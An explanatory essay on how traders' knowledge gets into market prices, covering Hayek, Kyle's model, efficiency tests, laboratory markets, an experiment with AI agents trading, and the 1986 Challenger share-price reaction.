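# How individual reasoning reaches market prices, and what people who follow prices learn from them

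## How a price comes to contain what somebody knows

A market price is the amount at which people are currently buying and selling something, such as a tonne of tin, a share in a company or a government bond. Economists have long argued that prices also carry information. People trade on what they know, or think they know, and their trades move the price, so it becomes a rough summary of knowledge spread across many people. This idea is one reason people are advised to hold a fund that tracks the whole stock market instead of picking companies, and to look up the betting odds on an election instead of listening to a commentator.

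A common reply to the advice is that prices only collect views people formed elsewhere, so anyone who waits for the price learns late and learns a conclusion without the reasons for it. Each of these three claims could be true while the others are false.

The first claim is that the thinking happens before the trading. Economists use *aggregation* for the combining of information that many traders hold into one price. The *production of insight*, which is finding evidence or reasoning from it to a new conclusion, is a separate activity that a person, a team or a computer program has to do. The second claim is that there is a *lag* between when someone could have reached the conclusion and when the price reflects it. The third claim concerns the *follower*, someone who bases beliefs or trades on the price or on other people's trades without doing any analysis. The follower sees the price move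 but cannot tell from the price what evidence moved it.

Even if a price only compiles what people already know, it might form within seconds, and then a follower would lose very little by waiting for it. A follower may also have no use for the reasons behind it. And the claim about where the knowledge comes from could be wrong, since a strange price movement sometimes sends people looking for its cause, and they may find something nobody knew before.

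### Hayek's tin

Hayek made the best case for relying on prices in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), where he argued against central planning. He asked readers to suppose that somewhere in the world a new use for tin has appeared, or a source of tin has disappeared. Users of tin elsewhere do not need to know which. The price rises and they economise, and the effect spreads to tin's substitutes, to the substitutes for those, and to everything made from tin. Perhaps a handful of people know the cause, while tens of thousands adjust in the right direction. Hayek called this the price system's "economy of knowledge" and compared the people in it to an engineer watching a few dials.

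The same passage is an early and exact statement of what a price leaves out. Hayek wrote that people who follow prices "usually do not know why they are made to do what they do." He also describes the order of events that the claim about origins requires, in which some people know directly of the new demand and act on it, and everyone else responds to the price. So he grants that prices compile what people know and omit the reasons, but he denies that the omission matters to the tin user, and he thinks the effect spreads rapidly.

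The right action for a tin user depends only on how scarce tin is now. Someone deciding whether to open a mine has a harder problem, because a strike that will end next month and a permanent new industrial demand can produce the same price today. A price for delivery in five years would help, but it wouldn't show the cause either. The example is also limited to knowledge of what Hayek called "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a half-empty ship, an idle machine or surplus stock in a warehouse. He treated scientific knowledge separately and accepted that well-chosen experts might command it best. The tin price conveys a fact that somebody came across in the course of business, but many disputes about following markets concern conclusions that somebody had to work out, often from evidence available to everyone.

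### What a trade does to a price

A tin user acts on local knowledge by using less tin. Someone who concludes that a company's shares are too cheap has to buy them, and the purchase moves the price.

In many financial markets the other side of that purchase is a dealer, or *market maker*, who stands ready to buy from anyone at one price and to sell at a slightly higher one. Liquid Context's 2026 essay *Two Concepts of Markets* describes such a dealer as watching whether buyers or sellers are crowding in, rather than judging what the shares are ultimately worth. She watches this because the price may move against her before she can sell the shares she holds. A customer may also know something she does not. When nearly everyone wants to buy, she widens the gap between her two prices or steps back, and the next buyer has to pay more. What a buyer knows can therefore affect the price without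 the dealer ever learning it.

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) sets out the standard model of this process. Its simplest version has a single round of trading, in which market makers set the price. One *informed trader* trades on a signal or analysis that the price does not yet reflect, and *noise traders* trade for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, such as needing cash.

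The asset will turn out to be worth $v$, which follows a normal distribution with mean $p_0$ (the price before trading) and variance $\Sigma_0$. The noise traders' orders add up to $u$, which averages zero and has standard deviation $\sigma_u$. The informed trader sees $v$ but not $u$, and orders $x$ shares. The market makers see only the total, $x + u$, and set the price equal to their best estimate of $v$ given that total. Kyle shows that there is exactly one equilibrium in which both sides follow straight-line rules:

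$$x = \beta\,(v - p_0), \qquad p = p_0 + \lambda\,(x + u)$$

$$\beta = \frac{\sigma_u}{\sqrt{\Sigma_0}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sqrt{\Sigma_0}}{2\,\sigma_u}$$

If each share bought raises the price by $\lambda$, an order of $x$ shares earns the informed trader $(v - p_0 - \lambda x)\,x$ on average. This profit is largest at $x = (v - p_0)/2\lambda$, so $\beta = 1/2\lambda$. The market makers know this, so they set $\lambda$ to the slope of their best estimate of $v$ on the total order, which gives $\lambda = \beta\Sigma_0/(\beta^2\Sigma_0 + \sigma_u^2)$. Solving the two equations for $\beta$ and $\lambda$ gives the constants above.

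In a numerical example, shares trade at $100, the standard deviation of their value is $10, and the standard deviation of noise trading is 1,000 shares. Then $\beta$ is 100 and $\lambda$ is 0.005, so a net order of 200 shares moves the price by a dollar. The informed trader knows that the shares are worth $120 and can choose how many to buy.

| Shares bought | Expected price | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
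| 1,000 | $105 | $15,000 |
| 2,000 | $110 | $20,000 |
| 3,000 | $115 | $15,000 |
| 4,000 | $120 | $0 |

The trader buys only 2,000 shares because each further share raises the price of the whole order, and an order large enough to move the price all the way to the true value would earn nothing. The expected price therefore moves half the distance, from 100 to 110. That fraction is $\lambda\beta$, which equals one half whatever the two standard deviations are.

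Someone who sees the price at $110 has a best estimate of $110 for the shares' value, with a standard deviation that has fallen from $10 to about $7. There is still roughly one chance in thirteen that the shares are worth less than $100 and that the price moved the wrong way because noise traders happened to be buying. A follower who buys at $110 on this day gains $10 a share once the truth comes out. But the follower cannot tell this day from days when the same rise meant nothing, and the average gain over all days with that rise is zero.

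Kyle then extends the model to many rounds of trading. The informed trader spreads the purchases out, and the private information enters the price at a steady rate until the price contains all of it at the end of trading. In this model, the price lags because the only person with the information chooses the most profitable pace. A rival with the same information would give that person a reason to trade faster.

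### Why anyone takes the other side

The market needs noise traders. In the example, the informed trader makes an average of $5,000 a round across all the values the shares might have, and the noise traders lose the same amount. If noise trading doubles, the informed trader orders 4,000 shares instead of 2,000 and makes twice the profit, but the expected price still ends at $110. If noise trading vanishes, the market makers can infer what the informed trader knows from the order, so they raise the price at once and the informed trader makes no profit.

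*Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982), published three years before Kyle's model, shows how general the difficulty is. Its theorem concerns people who have already made every exchange that suits them, agree on how to interpret evidence, and have no taste for gambling. If each of them then receives some private information, they still will not trade, provided that their rationality is *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The only motive left for trading is the hope of a favourable bet, and a bet that favours one side hurts the other, so your willingness to sell to me is evidence that I should not buy.

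Milgrom and Stokey illustrate the reasoning with a small bet between two people, here called Ann and Ben. The two can bet a dollar on whether A or B will happen, and Ann wins if A happens. A gauge with five positions carries information about the outcome, but Ann and Ben can each read it only roughly.

| Gauge | Chance of this reading and A | Chance of this reading and B | Ann sees | Ben sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
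| 1 | 20% | 5% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 5% | 15% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 5% | 5% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 15% | 5% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 5% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the gauge reads 3. Ann sees "3 or 4" and puts the chance of A at two thirds. Ben sees "2 or 3" and puts the chance of B at two thirds. Ann wants to bet on A and Ben on B, and if they reason no further, they will. But Ben would refuse to bet if the gauge read 1, where A is much more likely. So if Ann saw "1 or 2" and found Ben willing, she would know that the reading was 2, where B is three times as likely as A, and she would refuse. Ben, seeing "2 or 3" and finding Ann willing, can therefore rule out 2. The same argument, starting from the other end of the gauge, lets Ann rule out 4. Both now know that the reading is 3 and that A and B are equally likely, so anyone even slightly averse to risk would refuse the bet.

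Prices can move in this world even though nobody trades. Milgrom and Stokey show that when the market reopens there is an equilibrium in which the change in prices reveals everything the traders know between them. In any equilibrium, each trader may as well ignore the private signal and go by the price change alone. Under those conditions a follower would be as well informed as anybody, contrary to what the claims about lateness suggest. Milgrom and Stokey close by asking why traders would gather information they cannot profit from, and how it gets into the price if those who have it do not trade on it. Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021), a post on an economics blog, objects that the theorem cannot answer these questions because it assumes people can already calculate the equilibrium price, and so skips the process by which a price forms.

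Kyle's noise traders are one solution to this problem. Because some people sell merely to get cash, a seller's willingness to sell no longer proves that the buyer is making a mistake. Research can then earn back its cost, which matters more once many investors stop doing any. Recent data are consistent with this account. Liquid Context reports a working paper on *prediction markets*, which trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, so the price is roughly the event's probability. Prices there were accurate, with contracts at about 70% paying out about 70% of the time, and fewer than 3% of accounts drove the accuracy. The other accounts supplied most of the volume, and the skilled traders profited from their losses.

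### Price moves that may carry no news

Kyle's straight line between the size of an order and the movement of the price does not survive contact with detailed records. For Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, the Tokyo Stock Exchange's operator supplied every order from every account between 2012 and 2019. They measured how far the price moved, on average, while a trader worked through a run of purchases or sales totalling $Q$ shares, and found

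$$\text{price change} \approx c\,\sigma_D \sqrt{Q/V_D}$$

where $\sigma_D$ is the stock's daily volatility, $V_D$ its daily trading volume, and $c$ averages about 0.84. The exponent came out at 0.489 across 2,299 stock samples, and at 0.500 after a correction for the bias of the estimate. An order for 1% of a day's volume moves the price by about 8% of a day's volatility, and an order four times as large moves it only twice as far. The same rule held for individual traders, whatever their strategies.

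This matters to people who follow prices because it may indicate why prices move. In *The "double" square-root law*, Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025) shuffled the traders' identities in the same exchange's data to build fictitious large orders from unrelated traders' trades. The fictitious orders moved prices just as real ones did. They also found that the effect of a single order fades with time. They conclude that trades move prices essentially mechanically, by putting pressure on the available supply of buyers and sellers, and not because the market responds to what the trader knows.

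The shuffling result is less decisive than it sounds, because Kyle's market makers can't see who is trading either. In his model, too, an uninformed trader's order moves the price as much as an informed trader's. The fading is harder for his model to explain, since its prices show no tendency to drift back. But Maitrier and colleagues cite a model by Saddier and Marsili in which dealers try to detect informed traders, and it produces both the square root and a fading impact. The origin of the law is still in dispute, but on either view, people who follow prices may see a single move that reflects no information.

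### How much the price already contains

*Market efficiency* is the degree to which prices already reflect a given body of information, so a claim that a market is efficient needs to specify which information. The usual classification comes from *Efficient Capital Markets*, a review of the evidence by Fama (1970). A market is efficient in the weak form if prices reflect all the information in past prices, so that nobody can profit by studying charts. In the semi-strong form, prices also reflect all obviously public information, such as company accounts. In the strong form, they reflect everything that anyone knows, including secrets.

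Fama judged that the evidence supported the weak and semi-strong forms but contradicted the strong form in at least two cases. Prices did not reflect everything that corporate insiders knew about their firms, or everything that specialists on the New York exchange learned from seeing orders waiting to execute. He used the strong form as a benchmark and did not expect it to be literally true.

Fama wrote that disagreement about what public facts imply does not make a market inefficient unless some investors can consistently evaluate those facts better than the evaluations reflected in the price. The evidence he had was discouraging for investors who hoped to do this. Michael Jensen had studied 115 American mutual funds over 1955 to 1964. After ten years, their investors had on average about 15% less than a mixture of the market and a riskless asset would have given them at the same level of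 risk. With all fees and estimated commissions added back, the gap was close to zero. The fund managers were full-time professionals with good contacts, so this is strong evidence for following prices as a general policy. But an average over 115 funds cannot show that no one ever reached the answer to a particular question before the price reflected it.

To see whether a price moved before or after a piece of news, economists use an *event study*, a method that measures how far a price moved around a dated event, beyond what the wider market explains. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, gives the usual recipe. Take a stretch of ordinary trading before the event, and estimate how the share's daily return $R_{it}$ normally goes with the market's return $R_{mt}$. Then, for each day around the event, subtract the return that this relation predicts:

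$$AR_{it} = R_{it} - (\hat\alpha_i + \hat\beta_i R_{mt})$$

The remainder is the abnormal return. If a share normally rises 1.2% when the market rises 1%, but one day rises 3% when the market rises 1%, its abnormal return that day is 1.8%. One such number is weak evidence, because share prices move for many reasons, so the researcher averages over many events of the same kind.

MacKinlay's example uses 600 quarterly earnings announcements by the 30 companies of the Dow Jones index from 1989 to 1993. He classed earnings more than 2.5% above analysts' average forecast as good news, earnings more than 2.5% below it as bad news, and the rest as a middle group. On the day of the announcement, the good-news shares had an average abnormal return of 0.965% and the bad-news shares one of −0.679%. Over the previous twenty trading days, the good-news shares had already gained 1.0% and the bad-news shares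 had lost 0.9%. Nearly half of the adjustment was therefore in the price before the announcement, and prices moved little after the following day.

So someone who watched the share price learned about the earnings later than those who had worked them out in advance, but earlier than those who waited for the company to announce them. Fama reports a more extreme case for annual earnings. Ball and Brown examined 261 large firms and concluded that, by the month of the announcement, no more than 10 to 15% of its information was still to come.

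The method has limits. MacKinlay sorted the announcements into good and bad after the fact, so nobody could have bought the good-news group twenty days ahead, and someone following a single share could not have told the early drift from ordinary price fluctuations. The averages do not show who was trading early, or whether those people had reasoned well or had inside information. The method also depends on prices responding promptly. If people need months to work out what an event means, a window of a few days around it will show a small effect, and the researcher may conclude that the event hardly mattered.

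One of the studies in Fama's review shows people inferring something from a trade. Myron Scholes looked at large public sales of existing shares and found that the price fell by one to two per cent on average, regardless of the size of the sale. If the added supply of shares had pushed the price down, larger sales should have lowered it more. Scholes concluded that buyers were reacting to the fact that somebody wanted to sell. The fall was largest when the seller was the company itself or one of its officers, and it was complete before insiders had to report their sales. The contrast with Tokyo, where size matters a great deal, probably arises because everyone knows that a public offering is taking place, while an order on an exchange is anonymous.

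### From a thought to a price

Together, these pieces form a sequence of five steps. The lag is the sum of the delays along the way, and a conclusion that fails at any step does not reach the price, even if it is sound.

1. Someone reasons to a conclusion that the price does not yet reflect. The things to establish are who did it, from what evidence, and when anyone could first have done it.

2. A tradable asset depends on the conclusion. Often none does. A historian who works out who wrote an anonymous pamphlet has nothing to buy.

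3. The person has capital or can persuade somebody who has it. Kyle's informed trader never runs short of money, and real ones do. Persuading a backer usually means explaining the argument, so at this link the reasons travel along with the conclusion, from one person to another and outside the price.

4. Someone trades. How much and how fast depends on what pays, and in Kyle's single round it pays to stop halfway.

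5. Others infer something from the trade. The dealer moves the quote, and followers see the new number and adjust their beliefs or their holdings. They may be right to. They may also be responding to a stranger who needed the cash.

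## Laboratory markets: how much of what traders know gets into the price

In a laboratory market, the experimenter gives traders their information, so she knows what each of them knows. She also knows what the asset will pay, so she can compare the price with that payoff and with what each trader could have worked out alone. Outside the laboratory, nobody can say what share of traders' knowledge has reached a price, because nobody knows everything the traders know.

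### Twelve students and two clues

Plott and Sunder (1983), in *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets*, ran eleven markets of this kind with students in Chicago, Pasadena and Ahmedabad. In the ninth, twelve students traded certificates that paid 50, 240 or 490 francs, a laboratory currency they later exchanged for money. The payment depended on whether the state was X, Y or Z, and the students knew these had probabilities of 35%, 45% and 20%.

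In each period the experimenters told half the students one of the two states that had not occurred, and told the other half the other. If the state was Z, half learned that it was not X and half that it was not Y. Everyone knew the clues were split this way, but not who held which. The students then traded aloud, and anyone could call out a price to buy or sell or accept someone else's.

A student given the clue "not X" knows the state is Y or Z, at odds of 45 to 20, so on that clue alone a certificate is worth 317 francs to her on average. The table lists the corresponding value for each clue, and the average price in the last period in which each state occurred.

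| State | Certificate pays | Worth to half the students | Worth to the other half | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50 | 210 ("not Y") | 157 ("not Z") | 50 |
| Y | 240 | 317 ("not X") | 157 ("not Z") | 240 |
| Z | 490 | 317 ("not X") | 210 ("not Y") | 489 |

When the state was Z, no trader's own clue justified paying more than 317 francs, but the price averaged 489. When the state was X, every trader's own clue justified paying at least 157 francs, but the price averaged 50.

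The students could work out the state by reasoning about each other's bids. A student with the clue "not Y" who hears others offering 300 can infer that they have ruled out X, because nobody else would pay that much. She has ruled out Y herself, so the state must be Z and the certificate must be worth 490. She starts buying above 317, which shows the students who had ruled out X that the state is Z. When the state is X, nobody bids above 210, and the students can infer that nobody has ruled out X.

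This took practice, and the learning wasn't steady. The first two times the state was X, the price averaged 100 and then 95. The third time it averaged 50, and in the next period, when the state was X again, it averaged 175.

### Bids that are hard to interpret

The same twelve students then traded in the tenth market, where the certificate now paid different sums to three groups of four and no student knew what the others would receive. Prices drifted upwards and then stayed at about the same level whatever the state was. In the last period for each state, prices were 134 francs away from the correct price on average.

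When a student bid 300 francs, the other students could not infer the bidder's clue. Given the payments in that market, the bid could have come from a student who had ruled out X, Y, or Z, depending on the bidder's group.

Plott and Sunder found two designs that avoided the problem. In one, used in the ninth market, the certificate paid every trader the same. The other kept the different payments but split the certificate into three claims, each paying only if its own state occurred. A bid for the X claim shows that the bidder has not ruled out X, however much the claim would pay her. After a period or two, the claim on the true state traded near its full value and the other two traded near zero. Theories of perfectly rational traders predict the same success in all three designs. In their 1988 *Econometrica* article, Plott and Sunder treat the one failure as evidence that the trading instruments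 matter.

### The attempt to reproduce it

The successes came from only five markets. Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2020), in *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information*, reran each of them four times with 144 students at Chapman University in California. They kept the original payments and sequence of states, and their auctioneer did not know the right prices.

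The prices did not settle at the true value. In the fourth market, the claim on X was worth 230 francs to the students who valued it most when X occurred. According to a 2019 draft of the study, the claim's price in the three periods when X occurred averaged 170, 215 and 215 francs in the original sessions, and 88, 107 and 98 in the new ones. Over all twenty sessions, a model in which traders use only their own clues came closer to actual prices than one in which the price reflects all the clues.

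Corgnet and colleagues also work out how far the two studies together should move somebody's opinion. Let $\pi$ be the probability that you gave the original finding beforehand, $\alpha$ the chance of a false positive (5%), and $\beta$ the chance that a study misses an effect that is really there. Then

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{success}) = \frac{(1-\beta)\,\pi}{(1-\beta)\,\pi + \alpha\,(1-\pi)}, \qquad P(\text{true} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{\beta\,\pi}{\beta\,\pi + (1-\alpha)(1-\pi)}$$

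Someone who began 50% confident that the effect was real should have become 95% confident after the original study, and should fall to 0.2% after the replication. The 0.2% is probably too low, because it assumes that the effect, if real, is as large as the original study reported, in which case the replication would almost certainly have detected it. A weaker tendency for prices to move towards the truth could be consistent with both studies. On one of the three measures, the share of price changes that moved towards the full-information price, the new data favoured that price over the one that traders' own clues would give.

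They then tried a design that Plott and Sunder had not, with separate claims for each state and the same payments for everyone, and it worked. In one of the two markets of this type, the claim on Z paid 525 francs when Z occurred. Its average price in periods with that state was 230 the first time, then 428, 531, 488 and 510. In all eight sessions, the price that would reflect every clue was the best predictor of actual prices by average distance, although in three of them the typical gap was still 70 francs or more. Most real prediction markets have this design, since a contract on an election pays every holder the same amount. In the journal version, *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2022), Corgnet and colleagues call aggregation fragile and expect it only in limited circumstances.

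Page and Siemroth (2021), in *How much information is incorporated in financial asset prices?*, estimate that prices reflect almost all public information and less than half of private information. They use data from a large collection of market experiments in which they could observe exactly what each trader knew. In Fama's terms, the result supports the semi-strong form of efficiency and counts against the strong form. People who follow prices can therefore learn most of the public information from them, but prices are a poor guide to what only a few traders know.

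### A conclusion nobody brought with them

Even so, the students in the ninth market came to believe that the state was Z while trading, and none of them had believed it beforehand. This single clean success is enough to show that aggregation can yield knowledge no participant held at the start, which is hard to reconcile with the view that prices only collect opinions formed elsewhere.

It is less clear whether this counts as producing insight. The students reasoned from evidence, including other people's bids, to a new conclusion. But the experimenters supplied every fact, and the twelve could have reached the same answer in seconds without trading by reading their clues aloud, though none of them had a reason to do so.

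A follower who saw only the final price of 489, without any clue, would also have learned the state. He could do so only because he had a list of the three possible states and what each one paid, which people who follow share prices don't have.

Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2017), in *Information aggregation in Arrow–Debreu markets*, asked their traders afterwards what they had learned. Twelve traders formed three groups of four, and a random draw labelled each group X or O. Everyone saw the labels of the other two groups but not their own. The market had four assets, one for each possible number of X groups from zero to three, and the asset that matched the true number paid 100.

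Suppose all three groups are X. Everyone sees two Xs and thinks a total of two or three is equally likely. The two corresponding assets should trade at about 50, and since everybody holds the same opinion, no bid conflicts with it. Traders can still work out the answer. If there were only two Xs, some traders would see just one, and they would bid for the asset that pays if there is one. Nobody is bidding for that asset, so there are three.

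With practice, the markets usually gave the correct asset the highest final price, as 29 of 35 did in the last five rounds. In those rounds, roughly 70% of the traders' guesses were also right, compared with the 50% expected if they had relied only on their own observations. The price did better than the average trader, but these figures suggest a milder conclusion than that of Choo and colleagues, who say that the traders largely remained ignorant and that a few good reasoners can set the price for everyone.

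### A security whose price cannot move

Even perfect reasoners can fail to get their knowledge into a price if the asset pays out in an unhelpful way. In 2012 the economist Michael Ostrovsky proved that this cannot happen with securities that are *separable*, a notion that DeMarzo and Skiadas had introduced in the late 1990s. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2026), in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, explain the condition for a security that pays $X(\omega)$ in state $\omega$. The security is non-separable if there are some prior probabilities, and some number $v$, for which

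$$E[X \mid \text{trader } i\text{'s clue}] = v \quad \text{for every trader } i \text{ and every clue that might arise,}$$

while the payoff itself remains uncertain. Every trader then agrees that the security is worth $v$, and nobody has a reason to trade.

Suppose Carol sees how one fair coin landed, Dan sees how another landed, and a security pays a dollar if the coins match. Whether Carol sees heads or tails, Dan's coin is equally likely to match hers or not, so she values the security at 50 cents. Dan values it at 50 cents for the same reason. The price can therefore stay at 50 cents forever, even though the two of them together know whether the coins match.

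Suppose instead that the security pays a dollar only if both coins show heads. If Carol's coin shows tails, she knows the security is worthless and sells until the price is zero. If it shows heads, she will pay up to 50 cents. Dan can therefore infer her coin from the price and trade until the price is correct. Ostrovsky's theorem shows that for securities like this one, the price ends at the true value in every equilibrium if rational traders can keep trading without limit.

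In theory, the matching security fails only when the odds are exactly balanced. If each coin lands heads 60% of the time, Carol's valuation is 60 cents or 40 cents, and her trade reveals her coin. But at 51%, her valuation is only a cent above or below 50, and in a real market a few noise traders would hide that difference. So in practice the security probably also fails when the odds are close to balanced.

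Galanis and Mikhalishchev show that only two types of security guarantee that the price will reflect traders' combined knowledge, however that knowledge is divided among them. The first pays one amount in a single state of the world and another amount in every other state. The second pays its highest amount in one state, its lowest in another, and a middle amount in all the rest. An election contract pays a dollar in many states, so its form alone does not guarantee that its price will reflect what traders know. They also prove that if traders can buy further information at a low enough cost, the price of a security that pays a different amount in every state will reflect what they know, whoever they are.

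### Hurrying and waiting

Someone has to trade first, but doing so isn't always profitable. Some prediction markets use an automatic dealer that sets the price by a formula. Under a common formula, the *logarithmic scoring rule*, a trader who moves an outcome's price from $p$ to $q$ earns an amount proportional to $\ln(q/p)$ if the outcome happens and to $\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$ if it does not.

Carol and Dan can trade the both-heads security under this rule, starting from a price of 25 cents. If Carol goes first, she moves the price to 0 or 50 cents and earns 0.216 units on average. Dan then knows both coins and earns 0.347 on average. If Dan goes first, he earns 0.216 and Carol earns 0.347. Each would rather trade second, because the first trade reveals that trader's coin to the other.

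Suppose instead that there is one coin in a closed box, and Carol and Dan each have a report on it that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. The price starts at 50 cents. The first to trade earns 0.193 on average and the second earns 0.126, because the first trade has already put part of the second trader's information into the price, so both now hurry to trade.

The computer scientists Yiling Chen and Bo Waggoner call clues like the two reports *informational substitutes*, since each is worth less once the other is out, and clues like the two coins *complements*. In their analysis, traders with substitutes reveal what they know at once, while traders with complements hold back for as long as they can. So the lag depends partly on how each trader's knowledge fits with everyone else's. Two analysts who have found the same problem in a company's accounts will race to trade on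 it, but an analyst whose conclusion becomes valuable only alongside a fact that somebody else holds may wait.

In Plott and Sunder's markets the two clues were complements, but several students held each one, so anyone who waited risked another student with the same clue trading first. A rival speeds up trading for the same reason in Kyle's model.

### If the price is better than my clue

If the price reflects everybody's clues, it is a better guide than any one clue, so a sensible trader should go by the price and ignore her own. But if every trader does that, no clue affects any trade, and the price cannot reflect the clues. Economists associate this puzzle with Martin Hellwig. Milgrom and Stokey's theorem also leaves open how clues get into the price. Choo and colleagues face the same problem. In theory, nobody in their market should trade at any price except the correct one, and it is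 hard to see how anyone finds that price without trading at wrong ones.

Much of the puzzle goes away because trading takes time. Equilibrium theory describes the price after traders have finished revising their beliefs, but the students in the ninth market had to start trading before there was such a price. Choo and colleagues describe a process in which traders first act on their own clues, which moves the price to the level those clues alone imply. Traders then revise their beliefs after seeing that price and trade again. So a trader has already used her clue by the time the price becomes a better guide than the clue.

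A price can also be more accurate than your own analysis without reflecting it. In the numerical example of Kyle's model, when a share's price had risen to $110, the best estimate of its value was also $110, with a standard deviation of about $7. If your analysis puts the value at $120, with an error that has a standard deviation of $10 and is independent of everyone else's, the price is the more accurate of the two. But weighting each by its precision gives $113.33, with a standard deviation of about $5.80, which is more accurate than either. Ignoring your analysis makes sense only if the price already reflects it, and as Grossman and Stiglitz argued, the price cannot always do so if analysis costs money.

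Some evidence suggests that real prices are much less informative than the puzzle assumes. Bond (2025), in *How well do financial prices aggregate dispersed information?*, derives a formula for how much information prices convey. Its main inputs are closely related to earlier findings on what the ratio of share prices to dividends can predict. He estimates that a single representative investor knows much more than the price conveys. He infers this from a model, because what investors know can't be observed directly, but it is consistent with Page and Siemroth's laboratory figure. He also estimates that the information is worth little to the investor who has it, which may be why a large gap between what investors know and what prices convey can last.

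People also read prices imperfectly. *Learning from unrealized versus realized prices*, an experiment with a single risky asset, attributes part of this to traders who fail to think through what a given price would imply, and suggests that this is one reason prices respond slowly to news. Such traders rely too heavily on their own clues, but in doing so they get those clues into the price.

### Markets of AI agents

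The newest experiments replace the students with language models. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) put three AI agents in each market. The agents took turns trading on whether a company's profits would pass a target, which depended on three yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be true or false. They traded with an automatic dealer, and the prompt listed how far various trades would move the price so that they did not have to calculate it. Eight models took part in twelve teams, and the first wave had 1,772 markets.

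Galanis set four levels of difficulty. All four securities were separable, so perfectly rational traders should have reached the right price every time.

| Level | Each agent knows | The answer is Yes if | True facts | Median probability on the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | one fact | at least two are yes | all yes | almost 1 |
| Medium | one fact | all three are yes | yes, yes, no | almost 1 |
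| Hard | one fact | all three are yes | all yes | 0.73 |
| Very hard | two facts, a different pair each | exactly two are yes | all yes | 0.50 |

At the easy level, the first agent sees a yes. The answer is then Yes unless both other facts are no, so the agent trades until the price is 0.75. The next agent infers from that price that the first agent saw a yes. It has a yes too, so it moves the price to 1.

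The very hard level is a disguised version of an old puzzle about people who can see everyone's hat except their own, and it is related to Choo and colleagues' design. The facts are A, B and C. Agent 1 sees that B and C are both yes, so the answer depends on A, and it sets the price at 0.5. If B and C had both been no, it would have set the price at 0, so everyone now knows that at least one of B and C is yes.

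Agent 2 sees A and C. If C were no, B would have to be yes, so Agent 2 would know all three facts and move the price to 0 or 1. It leaves the price at 0.5, so C must be yes. Agent 3, who has seen that A and B are yes, can now conclude from the unchanged price that all three are yes and that the answer is No.

The median market at this level was no more accurate than a coin toss, and in about a fifth of them the final price gave almost all the probability to the wrong answer. When Galanis separately asked the models to describe the hat puzzle, their descriptions were fairly accurate, but none of them seems to have recognised it in the market. He notes that people are similarly limited, since most subjects in comparable experiments manage no more than two steps of reasoning about what others know. Each market contained all the necessary facts and the security was suitable, so the markets that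 failed did so because no trader was able to make the last inference.

Letting the agents trade longer or post comments did not help, nor did telling them to plan ahead or describing the results of earlier markets to them. Teams with higher scores on a general index of model ability had fewer very inaccurate markets, but their typical market was not measurably more accurate. An agent's earnings rose with its own ability and fell with the ability of the other agents.

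In April 2026 Galanis ran 576 more markets with the strongest models then available, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These found the right price more often than the older models at the three lower difficulty levels. At the very hard level they failed about as often, but they left the price near 0.5, whereas the older models had often been confidently wrong. A follower loses less money on a price near 0.5, but he would also take it to mean that the answer was still unknown, when the three agents held all the facts needed to settle it.

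## The Challenger explosion, 1986: a share price ahead of the official inquiry

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Four publicly traded companies had done most of the work of building and servicing it. By the end of the day one of them, Morton Thiokol, had lost about 12% of its market value, while the others had lost 2 or 3%. In June a presidential commission concluded that a seal in one of Thiokol's booster rockets had failed. The episode is the strongest piece of evidence against the claim that people who follow prices learn late. The commission's finding provides a right answer to compare the prices with, as in a laboratory market.

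### The trading on 28 January

*The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market* (Maloney and Mulherin, 2003) reconstructed the trading from minute-by-minute records. The shuttle exploded at 11:39 a.m., and the Dow Jones news wire reported it at 11:47. Thiokol, which made the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters, was then trading at $37.50. Within five minutes sellers had pushed the price down to $37, and at 11:52 the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in the shares because sell orders far outnumbered buy orders.

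The other three kept trading and fell fast. Rockwell, which built the shuttle itself and its main engines, was down 6% by 11:55. Lockheed, which managed ground support, was down 5% by 11:58, and Martin Marietta, which made the external fuel tank, was down 8.5% by 12:06. At 12:36 a block of 50,000 Thiokol shares traded at $35 on another market, Nasdaq, and trading in Thiokol resumed in New York at the same price eight minutes later. The table shows how far each share had moved from its 11:30 price, except in the last row, which shows the change from the previous day's close.

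| Time | Morton Thiokol | Lockheed | Martin Marietta | Rockwell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | halted | −5.8% | −3.2% | −5.8% |
| 12:36 p.m. | −6.0% | −4.8% | −8.1% | −1.8% |
| 1:00 p.m. | −7.7% | −4.8% | −6.7% | −4.3% |
| Close | −11.9% | −2.1% | −3.3% | −2.5% |

The prices suggest that the stock market identified the guilty company during the afternoon, rather than within minutes as Maloney and Mulherin conclude. When Thiokol's shares first traded again, they had lost less than Martin Marietta's, and at one o'clock they had lost only a point more. The gap opened in the afternoon, as Thiokol's shares kept falling and the other companies' shares recovered.

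The claim of "within minutes" therefore depends on the trading halt, when dealers found buyers for the other three companies but not for Thiokol. But Thiokol's shares normally traded about half as often as Martin Marietta's or Rockwell's, and less than a third as often as Lockheed's, so the same amount of selling would have overwhelmed its market first. A thin market doesn't explain the rest of the day, though. By the close, traders had exchanged 1.74 million Thiokol shares, about seventeen times the usual number and more than the other three combined. The fall was more than six standard deviations from the company's average daily return, and the price stayed down over the next two months while the other three matched or beat the market. The lag was therefore probably a few hours, which is still very short.

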